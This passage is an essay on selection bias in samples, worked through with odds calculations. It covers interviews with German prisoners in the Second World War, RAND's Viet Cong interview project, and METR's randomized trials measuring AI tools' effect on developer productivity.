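For a yes-or-no attitude, such as trust in Hitler, the steps combine by multiplication. The *odds* of trust are the share of soldiers who trust him divided by the share who do not. If trusting soldiers are k times as likely as the others to pass a step, that step multiplies the odds by k:

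odds among interviewed prisoners = odds in the army × k₁ × k₂ × k₃ × k₄

The four factors stand for front, capture, survival and selection for interview, and each applies only to the men who passed the earlier steps. If 60% of interviewed prisoners trusted Hitler, the odds of trust among them were 1.5 to 1. If men who trusted him were half as likely to be captured by the Allies as men who did not, and the other steps made no difference, the odds in their units were 3 to 1, meaning that 75% trusted him.

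Frankness needs separate treatment because it affects what prisoners answer, whereas the other steps affect who answers. If one in five prisoners who trusted Hitler hid it, and nobody falsely claimed to trust him, a recorded 60% would mean that 75% of the prisoners trusted him. Correcting for the effect of capture as well would give 86% in the units, or odds of 6 to 1. These values are invented, and nobody measured the real ones.

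Serving in the West was the first condition for entering the studies. If the war in the East hardened Nazi beliefs, a sample without the Eastern Front understates them. If small groups survived better in the West, the sample overstates how far such groups held the whole army together. Some prisoners had served in the East earlier, but they do not fill this gap well. Bartov notes in *Hitler's Army* (1991) that in the last months of the war, tens of thousands of German soldiers in the East tried to reach the Western Allies to surrender. Those who succeeded entered the Western prisoner-of-war cages because they wanted to stop fighting.

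Capture probably lowered measured morale too, by an amount that depended on the kind of battle. In *First-Hand Report on the German Soldier*, written for the *New York Times*, Denny (1945) described prisoners in a cage just behind the front. One was a middle-aged farmer who had got "lost from his unit" and hoped that the Americans would pick him up. Another was an SS sergeant caught while trying to evacuate wounded men from a surrounded house. Denny argued that encirclements brought in many brave men along with those willing to be captured, but he still thought the prisoners' morale was probably much lower than that of the soldiers still fighting. The value of k for capture is close to 1 when a whole unit is trapped and far below 1 when men slip away one at a time.

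The sample also left out men who fought to the death, and propaganda could have kept out others. Denny's prisoners had heard that Americans shot captives, especially SS men, and a soldier who believed this had a strong reason not to surrender. The soldiers most receptive to Nazi propaganda may therefore have been the least likely to be captured and questioned.

How the selection of prisoners affects the results depends on the question. The leaflet figures leave out every prisoner who remembered no leaflet theme. Among prisoners taken in early February who remembered a theme, 76% recalled promises of good treatment or survival. If only half of the prisoners taken then had remembered a theme, that would be 38% of the total. The 53 men in the Mediterranean were chosen because they had deserted or might have. Their answers help explain why men left, but are little help in explaining why others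 stayed. The American interviews with Viet Cong defectors have the same problem.

Denny saw that most Nazis in the cage denied their beliefs or said they had joined the party to get a good job. Prisoners also claimed that they had usually slept through the army's indoctrination lectures, which the sociologists Shils and Janowitz thought was probably not entirely true. Both observations suggest that the interviews understate Nazi conviction, although a prisoner whose comrades or officers could hear him might have exaggerated his loyalty.

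Prisoners seldom discussed whether the war was right unless an interrogator pressed them, and Shils and Janowitz took this as a sign that the question didn't matter to them. But the prisoners may have stayed silent because people rarely volunteer beliefs that everyone around them shares. When pressed, most said that Germany had been forced to fight for its life, which was also what their government told them.

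### Trust in Hitler, month by month

The monthly polls asked prisoners whether they trusted Hitler. According to the text in Schramm, more than 60% said they did in all but two samples from the Normandy landings in June 1944 to January 1945, and the January figure was nearly as high as June's. Trust then fell to a low of 30% as the army began to break up. In March 1945 about a third of prisoners still trusted Hitler, though only a tenth thought Germany had any chance of success.

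Comparing one month with the next would remove a constant bias, as the operators of the Facebook vaccination survey argued for theirs, but the bias in the prisoner polls probably changed. Denny reports that German morale rose to its highest point since the landings when the army attacked on 16 December, and an advancing army loses prisoners in different ways from a retreating one. The March fall in trust is harder to attribute to capture. Allied troops were by then cutting off large formations, which should have brought in more loyal soldiers and raised measured trust, but it fell by about half. Exhaustion, or a new willingness to disown a losing leader, could still account for part of the drop.

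Murray Gurfein and Janowitz published the polls in 1946 in *Trends in Wehrmacht Morale*. Their main finding, according to a passage reproduced in the blog post *Ideological Motivations of German Soldiers*, was that Hitler kept the loyalty of more than half of his army until March 1945. They called this loyalty an "ideological prop" and described the average soldier's ideology as remarkably steadfast. Two years later, Janowitz and Shils described the ordinary infantryman as utterly apolitical but intensely devoted to Hitler. They treated that devotion as a personal attachment to a protective father figure rather than political conviction.

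Both articles rely on the same polls, so the difference comes from how they define the outcome, not from sampling. If trust in Hitler counts as Nazi conviction, most of the prisoners had some, and the claim that conviction mattered very little is doubtful even for them. If only support for the party and its programme counts, the claim is much easier to defend. Other interrogators drew a different conclusion. A wartime article by Peter Weidenreich, also based on interrogations, listed faith in Hitler beside comradeship, fear and good leadership as reasons why the Germans fought on.

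### Bartov's objection

Bartov, a historian of the German army, argues that the prisoners could not represent the average soldier. They had fought in the West, they had reasons to hide their opinions of a regime their captors considered criminal, and many were questioned when that regime was collapsing or gone. Most German soldiers fought in the East for most of the war. By the end of March 1945 the army there had suffered about 6.17 million casualties, four-fifths of the field army's losses on all fronts since June 1941.

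Suppose the East should get four-fifths of the weight in a conclusion about the whole army, in line with its share of the losses. If 60% of soldiers in the West trusted Hitler, they contribute 0.2 × 60, or 12 points, to the overall figure. The East, which is missing from the data, could add anywhere from 0 to 80 points, so the share for the whole army could be anywhere from 12% to 92%.

Bartov's more serious objection concerns the primary group itself. He follows three formations through the first year in the Soviet Union:

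| Formation | Strength at the start | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 18th Panzer Division | 17,174 men and 401 officers | 9,148 men and 323 officers by the end of March 1942 |
| 12th Infantry Division | 14,073 men and 336 officers in its combat element | 9,272 men and 341 officers in eleven months |
| Grossdeutschland Regiment | about 6,000 men | 4,070 men and 125 officers by the end of 1941 |

On 20 February 1942 Grossdeutschland came back from its last operation of the winter with three officers and about thirty men. That April, one company in the 12th Infantry Division contained soldiers from 17 different units. Yet both formations kept fighting. Bartov concludes that Shils and Janowitz had the order of events backwards, because the army fought most stubbornly after its small groups had mostly disappeared. In his account, those groups were replaced by Nazi ideology and harsh discipline,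 which led to about 15,000 executions.

A sample made up entirely of prisoners includes no one who fought on, so it lacks a comparison group. Suppose 80% of prisoners report that their unit had fallen apart before they surrendered. This supports the theory only if a smaller share of the men who fought on had lost their units. If the share among them was also 80%, the loss of the group does not help explain surrender. Bartov's evidence on divisions provides part of this comparison, though for another front.

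Bartov then argues that primary groups survived better in the West but few soldiers there fought to the last, while in the East the groups were gone and soldiers fought to the end. He attributes the difference mainly to ideology. But he also accepts that Germans were right to think they had a much better chance of surviving captivity in the West, so a man with no interest in Nazism would have had good reason to surrender to the Americans and keep fighting the Red Army. Shils and Janowitz had also allowed that fear of the Russians probably strengthened resistance. The comparison therefore counts against primary groups as the main explanation for resistance in the East, but it cannot separate the effect of Nazi beliefs from that of a realistic fear of capture.

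### Testing Bartov's own sample

Bartov's first book, *The Eastern Front, 1941–45*, was a close study of three combat divisions, as he confirms in the preface to *Hitler's Army*. Three divisions are about 2% of the 136 that invaded the Soviet Union. They were also atypical, since one was a tank division and another, Grossdeutschland, was an elite formation.

This hardly matters for the losses, because figures for the whole Eastern army also show heavy losses. It had more than a million casualties by late March 1942, a third of its strength, and most infantry formations had lost half their men by the previous November. The inference from losses to vanished groups is weaker, because only a little over a quarter of the million were dead or missing. Between November 1942 and October 1943 the army in the East had more than 1.5 million casualties, including the sick, but permanently lost fewer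 than 700,000 men. A soldier who was wounded twice counts twice in such totals, and the army tried to send men who recovered back to their old comrades.

The main question is how well that policy worked. An account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare says the army sent recruits to units from their own region and returned the wounded to their old regiments, which kept each regiment's social make-up fairly uniform. The site also presents the conclusion, opposite to Bartov's, that loyalty within the primary group survived inside the divisions for most of the war and left no gap for Nazi ideology to fill. Bartov in effect replies that the system broke down as early as 1941, when the army rushed mixed replacement battalions to the front without regard for old ties.

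Rass's *Menschenmaterial* (2003) studies a single formation, the 253rd Infantry Division, throughout 1939–1945. Its statistics show how many of the division's men had passed through Nazi organisations. Membership is evidence of exposure to Nazi ideas, but it was often compulsory for the younger men and does not show what they believed.

An ordinary infantry division is more typical of the army than Grossdeutschland, but it is still one division. *Soldiers into Nazis?*, a dissertation on the infantry's war in northwest Russia, handles this problem better by comparing three divisions from different regions of Germany, which can show whether region matters. A division also has many thousands of men, so two soldiers from the same town may never have met, and continuity in the division can hide rapid turnover in the platoons and companies where primary groups exist.

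The evidence on belief comes mostly from letters, which have gone through their own selection steps. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, uses letters and diaries to argue that ideology motivated ordinary soldiers. He thinks Bartov concentrates too much on racism and hatred of the enemy. In his account, many soldiers also believed in the promise of a national community without class divisions and thought Nazism had made good the failures of the First World War.

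Fritz acknowledges the limits of this material. Criticizing the government could bring a death sentence, and many of the men who had seen the most combat were the least able to write about it. But the censors left much of the mail unopened, two specialists who read thousands of letters found them surprisingly frank, and no one forced a soldier to praise Hitler. Censorship would make the letters look more loyal than their writers were, while interrogation probably made the prisoners look less loyal than they were.

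Fritz estimates that 40 to 50 billion letters were sent to and from the front. Historians quote only a few, and which ones they quote depends heavily on who kept and published them. Several of Fritz's quotations come from a published collection of letters by students who died in the war. Bartov likewise quotes a philosophy student and an engineering student. Educated young men may have been more inclined than farmers or factory workers to explain the war in terms of ideas.

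*Propaganda and Combat Motivation* (2019) uses records of German soldiers' combat performance and estimates of their potential exposure to Nazi radio, rather than letters or interrogations. Soldiers with more potential exposure were more likely to receive decorations for bravery, even after the analysis accounted for their social background, home district and indirect measures of how much combat they saw. This suggests that propaganda affected fighting. However, officers decided who received medals, and they may have favoured men who sounded like committed Nazis. The study also compares soldiers with one another, so it does not show how much of the army's endurance came from ideology.

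### Prisoners who did not know anyone was listening

British and American intelligence services also hid microphones in the quarters of selected prisoners and transcribed what they said to each other. Sönke Neitzel and Harald Welzer used these transcripts in *Soldaten* (2011), and Felix Römer studied those from an American camp at Fort Hunt, Virginia, in *Kameraden* (2012).

The recordings are valuable for judging frankness because they captured prisoners talking with no interrogator in the room. A man who had just denied being a Nazi to an American officer had less reason to deny it to his cellmate. But soldiers also boast to each other and avoid opinions that would make them unpopular. If prisoners also said little about politics to each other, it would be less likely that Shils and Janowitz got their result only because prisoners told interrogators what they wanted to hear.

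The recordings also cover more of the war than the polls of 1944–45, and some of the men described what they had seen or done in the East. But like the men in the polls, every speaker had been captured alive by the British or Americans, so the recordings include veterans of the East only if they had later left that front. Intelligence officers narrowed the group further by picking prisoners who might know something useful, such as submarine crews, airmen and senior officers. Agreement between the interviews and the recordings would therefore be good evidence about what Western captives thought, but much weaker evidence about soldiers the Western Allies never captured.

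### The 1948 claim with its scope restored

Much of the theory holds for German soldiers captured in the West in the last year of the war. They worried far more about their families and their own survival than about the party, and they remembered leaflets' offers of safety better than attacks on their leaders. But even for these soldiers, the claim that Nazism contributed very little needs qualifying, because for most of that year more than half of them trusted Hitler.

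The theory's prediction that soldiers stop resisting once their group dissolves does not hold for the whole army. In the East, units that had lost most of their men kept fighting. The losses were so large that this is hard to dispute, even if more of the old ties survived than Bartov allows. Why these soldiers kept fighting is less certain. Bartov's evidence is compatible with ideology, fear of Soviet captivity and fear of German courts martial, and Western interviewers never questioned most of the men who could have helped to separate these motives.

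## How surrender and defection shaped the Viet Cong interviews

A German soldier could end up in an Allied prison camp because tanks had cut off his unit, whatever he thought of the war. In Vietnam, American researchers also interviewed defectors, who had chosen to leave the insurgents. Measuring an army's commitment by interviewing its defectors means sampling people whose commitment failed. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, because the trait being measured determines who enters the sample.

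Suppose an insurgent army has 10,000 fighters, of whom 8,000 are committed and 2,000 are wavering. Each month the enemy captures 1% of each group, and 8 committed fighters and 72 wavering ones defect. Recruits with the same attitudes replace everyone who leaves, so morale never changes.

| Group | Committed | Wavering | Share committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole force | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Prisoners taken in a month | 80 | 20 | 80% |
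| Defectors in a month | 8 | 72 | 10% |

An interviewer who talks only to defectors finds that nine in ten had lost heart, and will find the same next month with 80 new defectors. In the odds formula used for the German prisoners, committed fighters are one thirty-sixth as likely to defect as those who have lost heart, so the odds of commitment fall from 4 to 1 among all fighters to 1 to 9 among the defectors.

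A change in the mix of interviewees can also create a false trend. With 76 prisoners and 24 defectors in every hundred interviews, about 63% would be committed. With 15 prisoners and 85 defectors, only about 21% would be, and the army would seem close to collapse. Both mixes occurred in the RAND Corporation's interviews in South Vietnam between 1964 and 1968.

### The first 145 interviews

The Viet Cong were South Vietnam's communist-led insurgents, organised politically as the National Liberation Front. In April 1964 the American Department of Defense asked RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the Air Force, to find out why the insurgents fought. Nobody had studied this systematically, because the government of Ngo Dinh Diem, which fell in November 1963, had refused American researchers access to prisoners and defectors. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (Donnell,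 Pauker and Zasloff, 1965) reported on 145 people the team interviewed between July and December 1964.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Southern prisoners | 52 | 36% |
| Southern prisoners who had gone to the North after 1954 and returned | 42 | 29% |
| Defectors from these two groups | 31 | 21% |
| Suspects whom the government had arrested | 16 | 11% |
| Northern prisoners | 4 | 3% |

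Southerners who had gone North and returned are known as *regroupees*. When the 1954 peace agreement divided Vietnam, the Viet Minh, who had just defeated the French, moved about 90,000 southern troops to the North. From 1959, many of them walked back through Laos to lead the insurgency.

The RAND team considered the regroupees and other veterans over thirty the backbone of the movement. These men saw the war as a continuation of the struggle for independence. Younger fighters had joined for reasons that included anger at local officials, lack of schooling and a wish to avoid the government's draft. The Viet Cong held them together with three-man cells and almost daily sessions of criticism and self-criticism, in which the men also aired their worries.

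Morale seemed to be rising. Prisoners said they had been most confident just before their capture, because their units had been growing and winning. They expected a long war that would end when the other side was worn out. Most defectors had left because they could not bear the hardship or the separation from their families, and many felt guilty about leaving.

The defectors' testimony that they still respected the movement's aims is more convincing because the sample was selected on the outcome. They had given up on the Viet Cong and had good reason to please the government that now held them. If they still respected those aims, the fighters who stayed probably respected them at least as much. A biased sample can still put an upper or lower limit on the true value when the direction of the bias is known.

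Donnell and colleagues were confident that their interviewees resembled other prisoners and defectors, and believed that, for the hard core of the movement, they also resembled the fighters still at large. They could predict an interviewee's political views fairly reliably from his intelligence, rank, length of service and time in the North, but they had found this pattern among people in custody. If captured veterans differed from those still fighting, predictions based on it would be wrong for the veterans still fighting.

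About a third of the interviewees belonged to the Communist Party. The team estimated that nearly all the officers and about a third of the troops in the main forces were members, with smaller shares in lower-level units. The sample therefore probably had a higher share of Party members than the movement as a whole. However, the team's membership estimates are a weak benchmark because they came largely from the same interviews. The team argued that the less committed fighters mattered less, since a well-run organisation could make good soldiers of them.

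Prison could also make people look more committed than they had been. The team noticed that some men captured less than two weeks earlier talked poorly, while those who had settled into prison talked freely and had strengthened one another's loyalty. A man facing years in jail also had reason to believe his sacrifice was worthwhile. By late November the team had decided its data would not support meaningful statistics and had switched to open-ended interviews, so the conclusion that morale was rising rests on the interviewers' judgment.

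RAND later commissioned a history of its work in Vietnam from Mai Elliott, who had interviewed prisoners and defectors for the project. In *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010), Brigham recounts how Zasloff and Donnell told the American commanders in Saigon that American policy and the South Vietnamese government's brutal treatment of peasants were driving people to join the Viet Cong. Most of the officers sat in stunned silence. The report came out in March 1965, the month the first American ground troops landed, and had little effect. Brigham believes this was because it gave President Johnson no workable alternative to escalation.

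### New questions under Leon Gouré

Some of RAND's managers wanted findings that officials could act on. Pauker proposed studying what the Viet Cong feared, and Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, took charge of a second phase that began in late December 1964. His team wrote new questionnaires about the effects of particular weapons and military operations.

The interviewees also changed. *Some Findings of the Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Study* (Gouré, Russo and Scott, 1966) drew on about 450 interviews from 1965. These included 39 North Vietnamese, compared with four in the first study, and 47 refugees, a group the first study did not list. The report concentrated on 160 captives and defectors and 35 refugees who had come into government hands since June. The first team had already worked in all four of the South Vietnamese army's corps areas. The fighters in the later study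 came from at least 52 Viet Cong battalions, 72 other units and three North Vietnamese regiments. However, even a sample with one man from every unit would be misleading if the man who came over was the least committed in his unit.

Most of the recent interviewees, including prisoners, now expected the government to win. They named aircraft and artillery as the most frightening weapons, and one squad leader reported that B-52 bombers had destroyed tunnels three to six metres underground. Villagers resented the Viet Cong's taxes and conscription, and most interviewees said villagers usually blamed the Viet Cong for drawing fire on them. Gouré and colleagues recommended still more surveillance and attack from the air, along with better propaganda and better treatment of potential defectors.

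Morale may well have fallen between 1964 and 1965, since American aircraft and troops had arrived in large numbers, but the two reports cannot show by how much. A fair comparison would require asking southern prisoners the same questions in both years, and separately doing the same with defectors.

The 1966 report states that its interviews are not a statistical sample and cannot show how the war is going. It also says that the Viet Cong's organisation was largely intact and that its forces had grown. Someone who read only the list of Viet Cong "vulnerabilities" would have missed how limited the evidence was.

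### Villagers who joined after an attack

The most disputed finding was that bombing did not drive villagers to join the Viet Cong. No interviewee said they had joined because of air or artillery attacks, and only a few knew of anyone who had. The refugees denied that any villagers had joined for this reason. Brigham says Gouré concluded that air power had little effect on peasants' loyalties.

The refugees could hardly have shown anything else, because a villager who responded to an attack by joining the Viet Cong, rather than by fleeing to a government town, could not be among them. Refugees might still have heard about neighbours who joined, but they had good reason not to mention them to people working with the government.

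The fighters' answers are only slightly better evidence. If 5% of fighters had joined because of the bombing, one would expect eight out of 160 drawn at random to say so, assuming they answered honestly. But if these recruits were only a fifth as likely as the others to be captured or to defect, and half of the ones interviewed hid their reason, the expected number falls below one, and an interviewer could easily hear no such answer.

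In 1964 some interviewees had made the opposite claim, that recruitment rose after attacks on villages. They too had a motive for saying so, since the Viet Cong made the same claim in their propaganda. Recruitment figures from bombed villages and from similar villages that were not bombed would have been better evidence than either set of statements.

Gouré's early findings attracted funding. According to Brigham, RAND's research budget for Vietnam grew almost overnight from $100,000 to $1 million after his first report, with much of the money coming from the Air Force. Gouré briefed officials in Saigon and Washington in December 1965 and January 1966, but his influence on policy is harder to establish. The military build-up had started by March 1965, so the two earlier reports he worked on, dated August, cannot have caused it. His briefings could still have encouraged officials to continue.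 Marilyn Young, another reviewer in the roundtable, argues that policymakers knew or could easily have learned what was wrong with the war, and that this made no difference.

Colleagues at RAND attacked Gouré's methods and findings, and government intelligence studies of air power contradicted him. He eventually lost his position as director of the project.

### Custody, interviewers and missing passages

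The project continued until December 1968. University of Miami Special Collections' *Rand Interviews in Vietnam collection* lists about 2,400 interviews with prisoners, defectors and refugees, totaling about 62,000 pages. The additional interviews gave researchers far more detail, but every interviewee had still ended up under the control of the same side in the war.

W. Phillips Davison, a RAND consultant who wrote a guide to the collection in 1972, acknowledged that many prisoners had suffered mistreatment or even torture during earlier interrogations. Interviewers usually introduced themselves as researchers studying conditions in Vietnam, but the people they questioned tended to assume, correctly, that the interviewers had some connection with the authorities. Some prisoners said they had been about to desert when the government caught them. That may have been true, but prisoners had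 reason to say it even if it wasn't.

Defectors had their own reasons to adjust their stories. *Political Motivation of the Viet Cong* (Zasloff, 1966) covers 71 regroupees, 56 of them prisoners and 15 defectors. Zasloff found that hunger, exhaustion and homesickness usually came first, and that once a man's morale had fallen, he tended to justify leaving by criticizing communism. A defector's political complaints may therefore be a result of his decision to leave. Some defectors had also gone through government indoctrination before RAND interviewed them.

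Most interviewees were peasants. By Davison's account, all the Vietnamese interviewers whose occupations he knew came from the urban middle class, and close to half had a university education. Two-thirds were born in North Vietnam, and 30% of those who gave a religion were Catholic, a group traditionally hostile to the communists. Davison thought the interviewers' differing political views probably offset one another, but those differences would not cancel any bias they shared as non-communists.

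David Hunt, a historian openly sympathetic to the Front, found transcripts in which interviewers argued with prisoners or asked leading questions. One asked why killing was "such a trifle" to the Front. Hunt thought other interviews were intelligent and dispassionate, and that the longer ones usually gave a more complex and favourable picture of the Front. If so, the length of an interview affected how favourable it was to the Front as well as how much detail it contained.

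Some testimony never reached the transcripts. Davison reported that one team leader occasionally cut passages about the mistreatment of prisoners to avoid losing access to police and military sites. Anthony Russo, who wrote the 1966 report with Gouré, later said that the cuts were Gouré's policy, that they included accounts of brutality against civilians, and that most of the staff complied. If Russo was right, later researchers cannot use the transcripts to find out how often such brutality turned people against the government.

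### Dinh Tuong before the Tet offensive

RAND conducted one long series of interviews in a single province, Dinh Tuong in the Mekong Delta, with 242 defectors and 43 prisoners. Working in one place let the researchers gather several accounts of the same villages and events. But only one of the 285 interviewees was born in the North, so the series provided almost no information about the North Vietnamese regulars fighting elsewhere.

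On 30 and 31 January 1968, at Tet, the lunar new year, the Front attacked more than a hundred cities and American bases across South Vietnam. In Dinh Tuong it briefly held parts of the provincial capital, My Tho. Hunt observed that the transcripts gave no warning of the offensive, although the last interviews took place only days before it. Taken at face value, the transcripts described a Front that was falling apart in 1967. A later study for RAND, which the *New York Times* quoted in 1972, concluded that almost the entire rural population of the province had been mobilised to support the attack.

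According to Hunt, defectors had left because they wrongly believed the Front was finished. People who still believed in it stayed, and some of them were preparing the offensive. The interviews therefore contained a lot of detail about the Front's problems but little about how it solved them.

The missing warning is weaker evidence of a biased sample than it first appears, because even a random sample of the Front's fighters might not have revealed an attack that few of them had been told about. Some of the decline was also real, since the Front had lost many people and much of its tax income after two years of heavy bombardment. Hunt pointed to a possible clue to the attack in a few late interviews, which indicated that the Front had resumed conscription towards the end of 1967. Anyone who already thought the Front was collapsing could easily have read this as desperation.

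Hunt found that the 43 prisoners gave accounts not very different in tone from those of the defectors, who made up the large majority of the sample. Correcting this imbalance by giving the prisoners more weight would therefore have changed the overall picture little. Pressure in custody may have pushed both groups towards the same story, or both may have been describing real difficulties. Hunt accepted that the difficulties might be real but thought the interviews too biased to establish that they were.

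### Konrad Kellen's opposite conclusion

The choice of interviewees does not explain the whole error, because Konrad Kellen relied on the same collection and did not make it. RAND brought him onto the project after Gouré, and he saw an enemy that would hold together rather than the weakening one Gouré had seen. His 1969 report was about cohesion in the enemy camp in 1966 and 1967, when many defectors in Dinh Tuong were predicting defeat. Woodford notes in *Saigon, 1965* that Gouré, Kellen and Elliott came to the work with very different perspectives and interpreted the evidence differently. In a recording that Gladwell uses in *Saigon, 1965 with Malcolm Gladwell*, Kellen recalls that he soon found Gouré "extremely partisan" in favour of South Vietnam.

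In the 1966 report, one set of answers could support both conclusions. Most interviewees expected the Viet Cong to lose, but they also thought the war would last a long time and the Americans would find it difficult to win. These answers show poor morale if morale means expecting victory, but they show much less if it means being willing to keep fighting, because people can fight on for years without expecting to win. The sociologists who studied German prisoners faced a similar problem in deciding whether trust in Hitler counted as Nazi conviction.

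Gouré's report covers 1965 and Kellen's covers later years, so their disagreement is not a clean test of how two analysts read the same evidence. A better test would have had both men independently classify the answers in the same transcripts. RAND had some of the tools for this. *Two Analytical Aids for Use with the Rand Interviews* (Denton, 1967) described a system for turning certain answers into numbers, when the collection already held over 1,000 interviews. Two analysts using such a system could have found out whether they disagreed about what people had said or about what it meant, but they could not have learned the views of fighters whom nobody had interviewed.

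### What a thousand defectors' cards could check

Carrier and Thomson (1966), in *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale*, studied Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms"), the government's programme for encouraging defection. They used interviews with many former Viet Cong and a larger source, the personnel cards of over a thousand people who had defected in 1965 and 1966.

Cards like these can show whether the interviewed defectors resembled defectors in general, at least in the traits the clerks recorded. Suppose the cards recorded rank, and 30% of the interviewed defectors were *cadres*, people with command or administrative duties, compared with 10% of those on the cards. The researchers could then give the cadres' answers less weight. They would still need to know how the thousand cards were chosen, because the cards covered only a small share of all defectors.

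Adding more cards could not show whether defectors resembled the fighters who stayed, because everyone with a card had defected. The researchers needed figures from outside the programme to make that comparison. If intelligence estimates had shown that cadres made up 20% of the Viet Cong but only 5% of the defectors, cadres would have been defecting at about a fifth of the rate of everyone else. That would suggest that the leadership was holding together, even if defectors said otherwise.

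Outside figures also help in judging the total. According to Bernard Fall, a writer on the war, 20,242 people came in through the programme in 1966, but they brought only 1,963 weapons and he believed most of them were unarmed civilians, so the total probably overstates the loss to the Viet Cong. By his count, at least 110,000 men deserted from the South Vietnamese army in the same year.

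## Volunteers in AI productivity trials and model rankings

Programmers in a trial of AI tools select themselves by agreeing to its terms, much as the Viet Cong defectors in RAND's sample selected themselves by deciding to leave the insurgency. If the terms require programmers to do half their work without AI, those who rely on it most are the most likely to refuse. Those who join may still hold back tasks they would hate to do without it. Public rankings of AI models also depend on volunteers, who write the test questions and vote on the answers.

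### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI tools speed up programmers who already know their code well. The researchers worked at METR, which also publishes the time horizon. They recruited through their professional networks and by approaching active contributors to large, popular GitHub projects, and they paid $150 an hour. The sixteen developers who took part had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code.

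Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Each task took about two hours. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and models among the best available in early 2025.

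Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought AI had cut it by 20%.

### Random assignment and random sampling

*Random assignment* uses chance to decide which tasks in a study get the treatment, in this case permission to use AI. It makes the two groups of tasks alike except for chance differences, so a large gap in completion time is good evidence of AI's effect on these tasks. *Random sampling* uses chance to decide which developers and tasks enter the study. Becker and colleagues used random assignment but not random sampling, so their result could be right for the 16 developers and wrong for most others.

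Meng's identity for the error of a sample average also applies here. The outcome is the percentage by which AI changes the time a task takes, σ measures how much that percentage varies from task to task, and ρ is the correlation between that percentage and whether the task is in the trial. The coin flip cannot reduce ρ because it happens after the tasks have entered the trial. If AI changed the time for every task by the same percentage, σ would be zero and the choice of volunteers wouldn't matter. Nobody can calculate ρ from the trial because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without, so the percentage is unknown even for the tasks in the trial.

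Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on tasks they were already expert in. They think it could substantially speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

A trial at Google got the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex programming task and found that AI shortened it by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Both trials used random assignment. The Google engineers were not working on code they had maintained for years, but their tools and task also differed, so comparing the trials cannot show how much the choice of people mattered. Paradis and colleagues warn against assuming the effect applies more broadly.

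The interval of 2% to 39% also leaves out part of the uncertainty about people, because it treats the tasks as independent observations and does not account for how another 16 developers might have differed. When Becker and colleagues resampled developers as well as tasks from their data, the interval became somewhat wider, but they could resample only people who had agreed to take part.

The researchers had considered that heavy users of AI might stay away. No one gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they were unlikely to join a later round because they did not want to give up AI on half their work. The trial had little data on heavy users. At first, only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer worked about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then reported having used Cursor for over 100 hours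 before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and with both included, the estimated effect of AI on experienced users' speed was roughly zero.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

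| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero. They also overlap, so the table doesn't show that AI helped the returning developers more than the new ones. METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

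Its main reason is that developers had become less willing to take part. More of them than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR was paying them to work on tasks they chose. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

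METR thinks both kinds of selection make AI look less useful than it is, and that its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. The lower pay may also have kept people away. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason people stayed away, but the trial data can't separate the effect of expectations from that of pay, because the pay and the tools changed at the same time.

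### How withheld tasks lower the measured effect

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time (six minutes) on 80 of them and 60% (72 minutes) on the other 20. Over all 100 tasks, AI would save 1,920 of 12,000 minutes, or 16%.

The developer now holds back 15 of the 20 tasks on which AI helps most. On the remaining 85, AI would save 840 of 10,200 minutes, or about 8%. Because a coin flip divides these 85 tasks fairly, the trial correctly measures the effect on them, but that effect is about half the effect on the developer's whole workload. Recruiting a thousand developers who did the same would only make the 8% estimate more precise.

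METR could not reverse this calculation to correct its own estimate because it would need to know how many tasks developers had held back and AI's effect on those tasks. Its survey recorded only how many developers had held back tasks. A developer who declines to take part removes all 100 tasks and never answers the survey.

Skipping tasks after the coin flip causes a different problem, because the two groups of tasks are then no longer alike. If developers abandon the hardest tasks they have to do without AI, the average time without AI falls, and AI again looks less useful. In the first trial, developers ran out of time on seven tasks without AI and six with it, a difference small enough to cause little bias. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task had turned out too hard, and both the developers' answers and a manual review suggested that the ban on AI was not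 the reason. In the second trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

The claim that the bias is downward assumes that AI helps most on the tasks where developers expect it to. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its developers expected AI to save them a lot of time and were slower with it. But people can be too optimistic about AI in general and still know which tasks it helps with most.

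An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some support for METR's view. It estimates a 12% speedup on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. An illustrative correction for missing tasks and developers gives an overall speedup of about 20%, but the author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large speedup and does not offer this figure as a best guess. The reanalysis shows that plausible selection could hide an effect several times the 4% measured for the new recruits, but it cannot establish that this happened.

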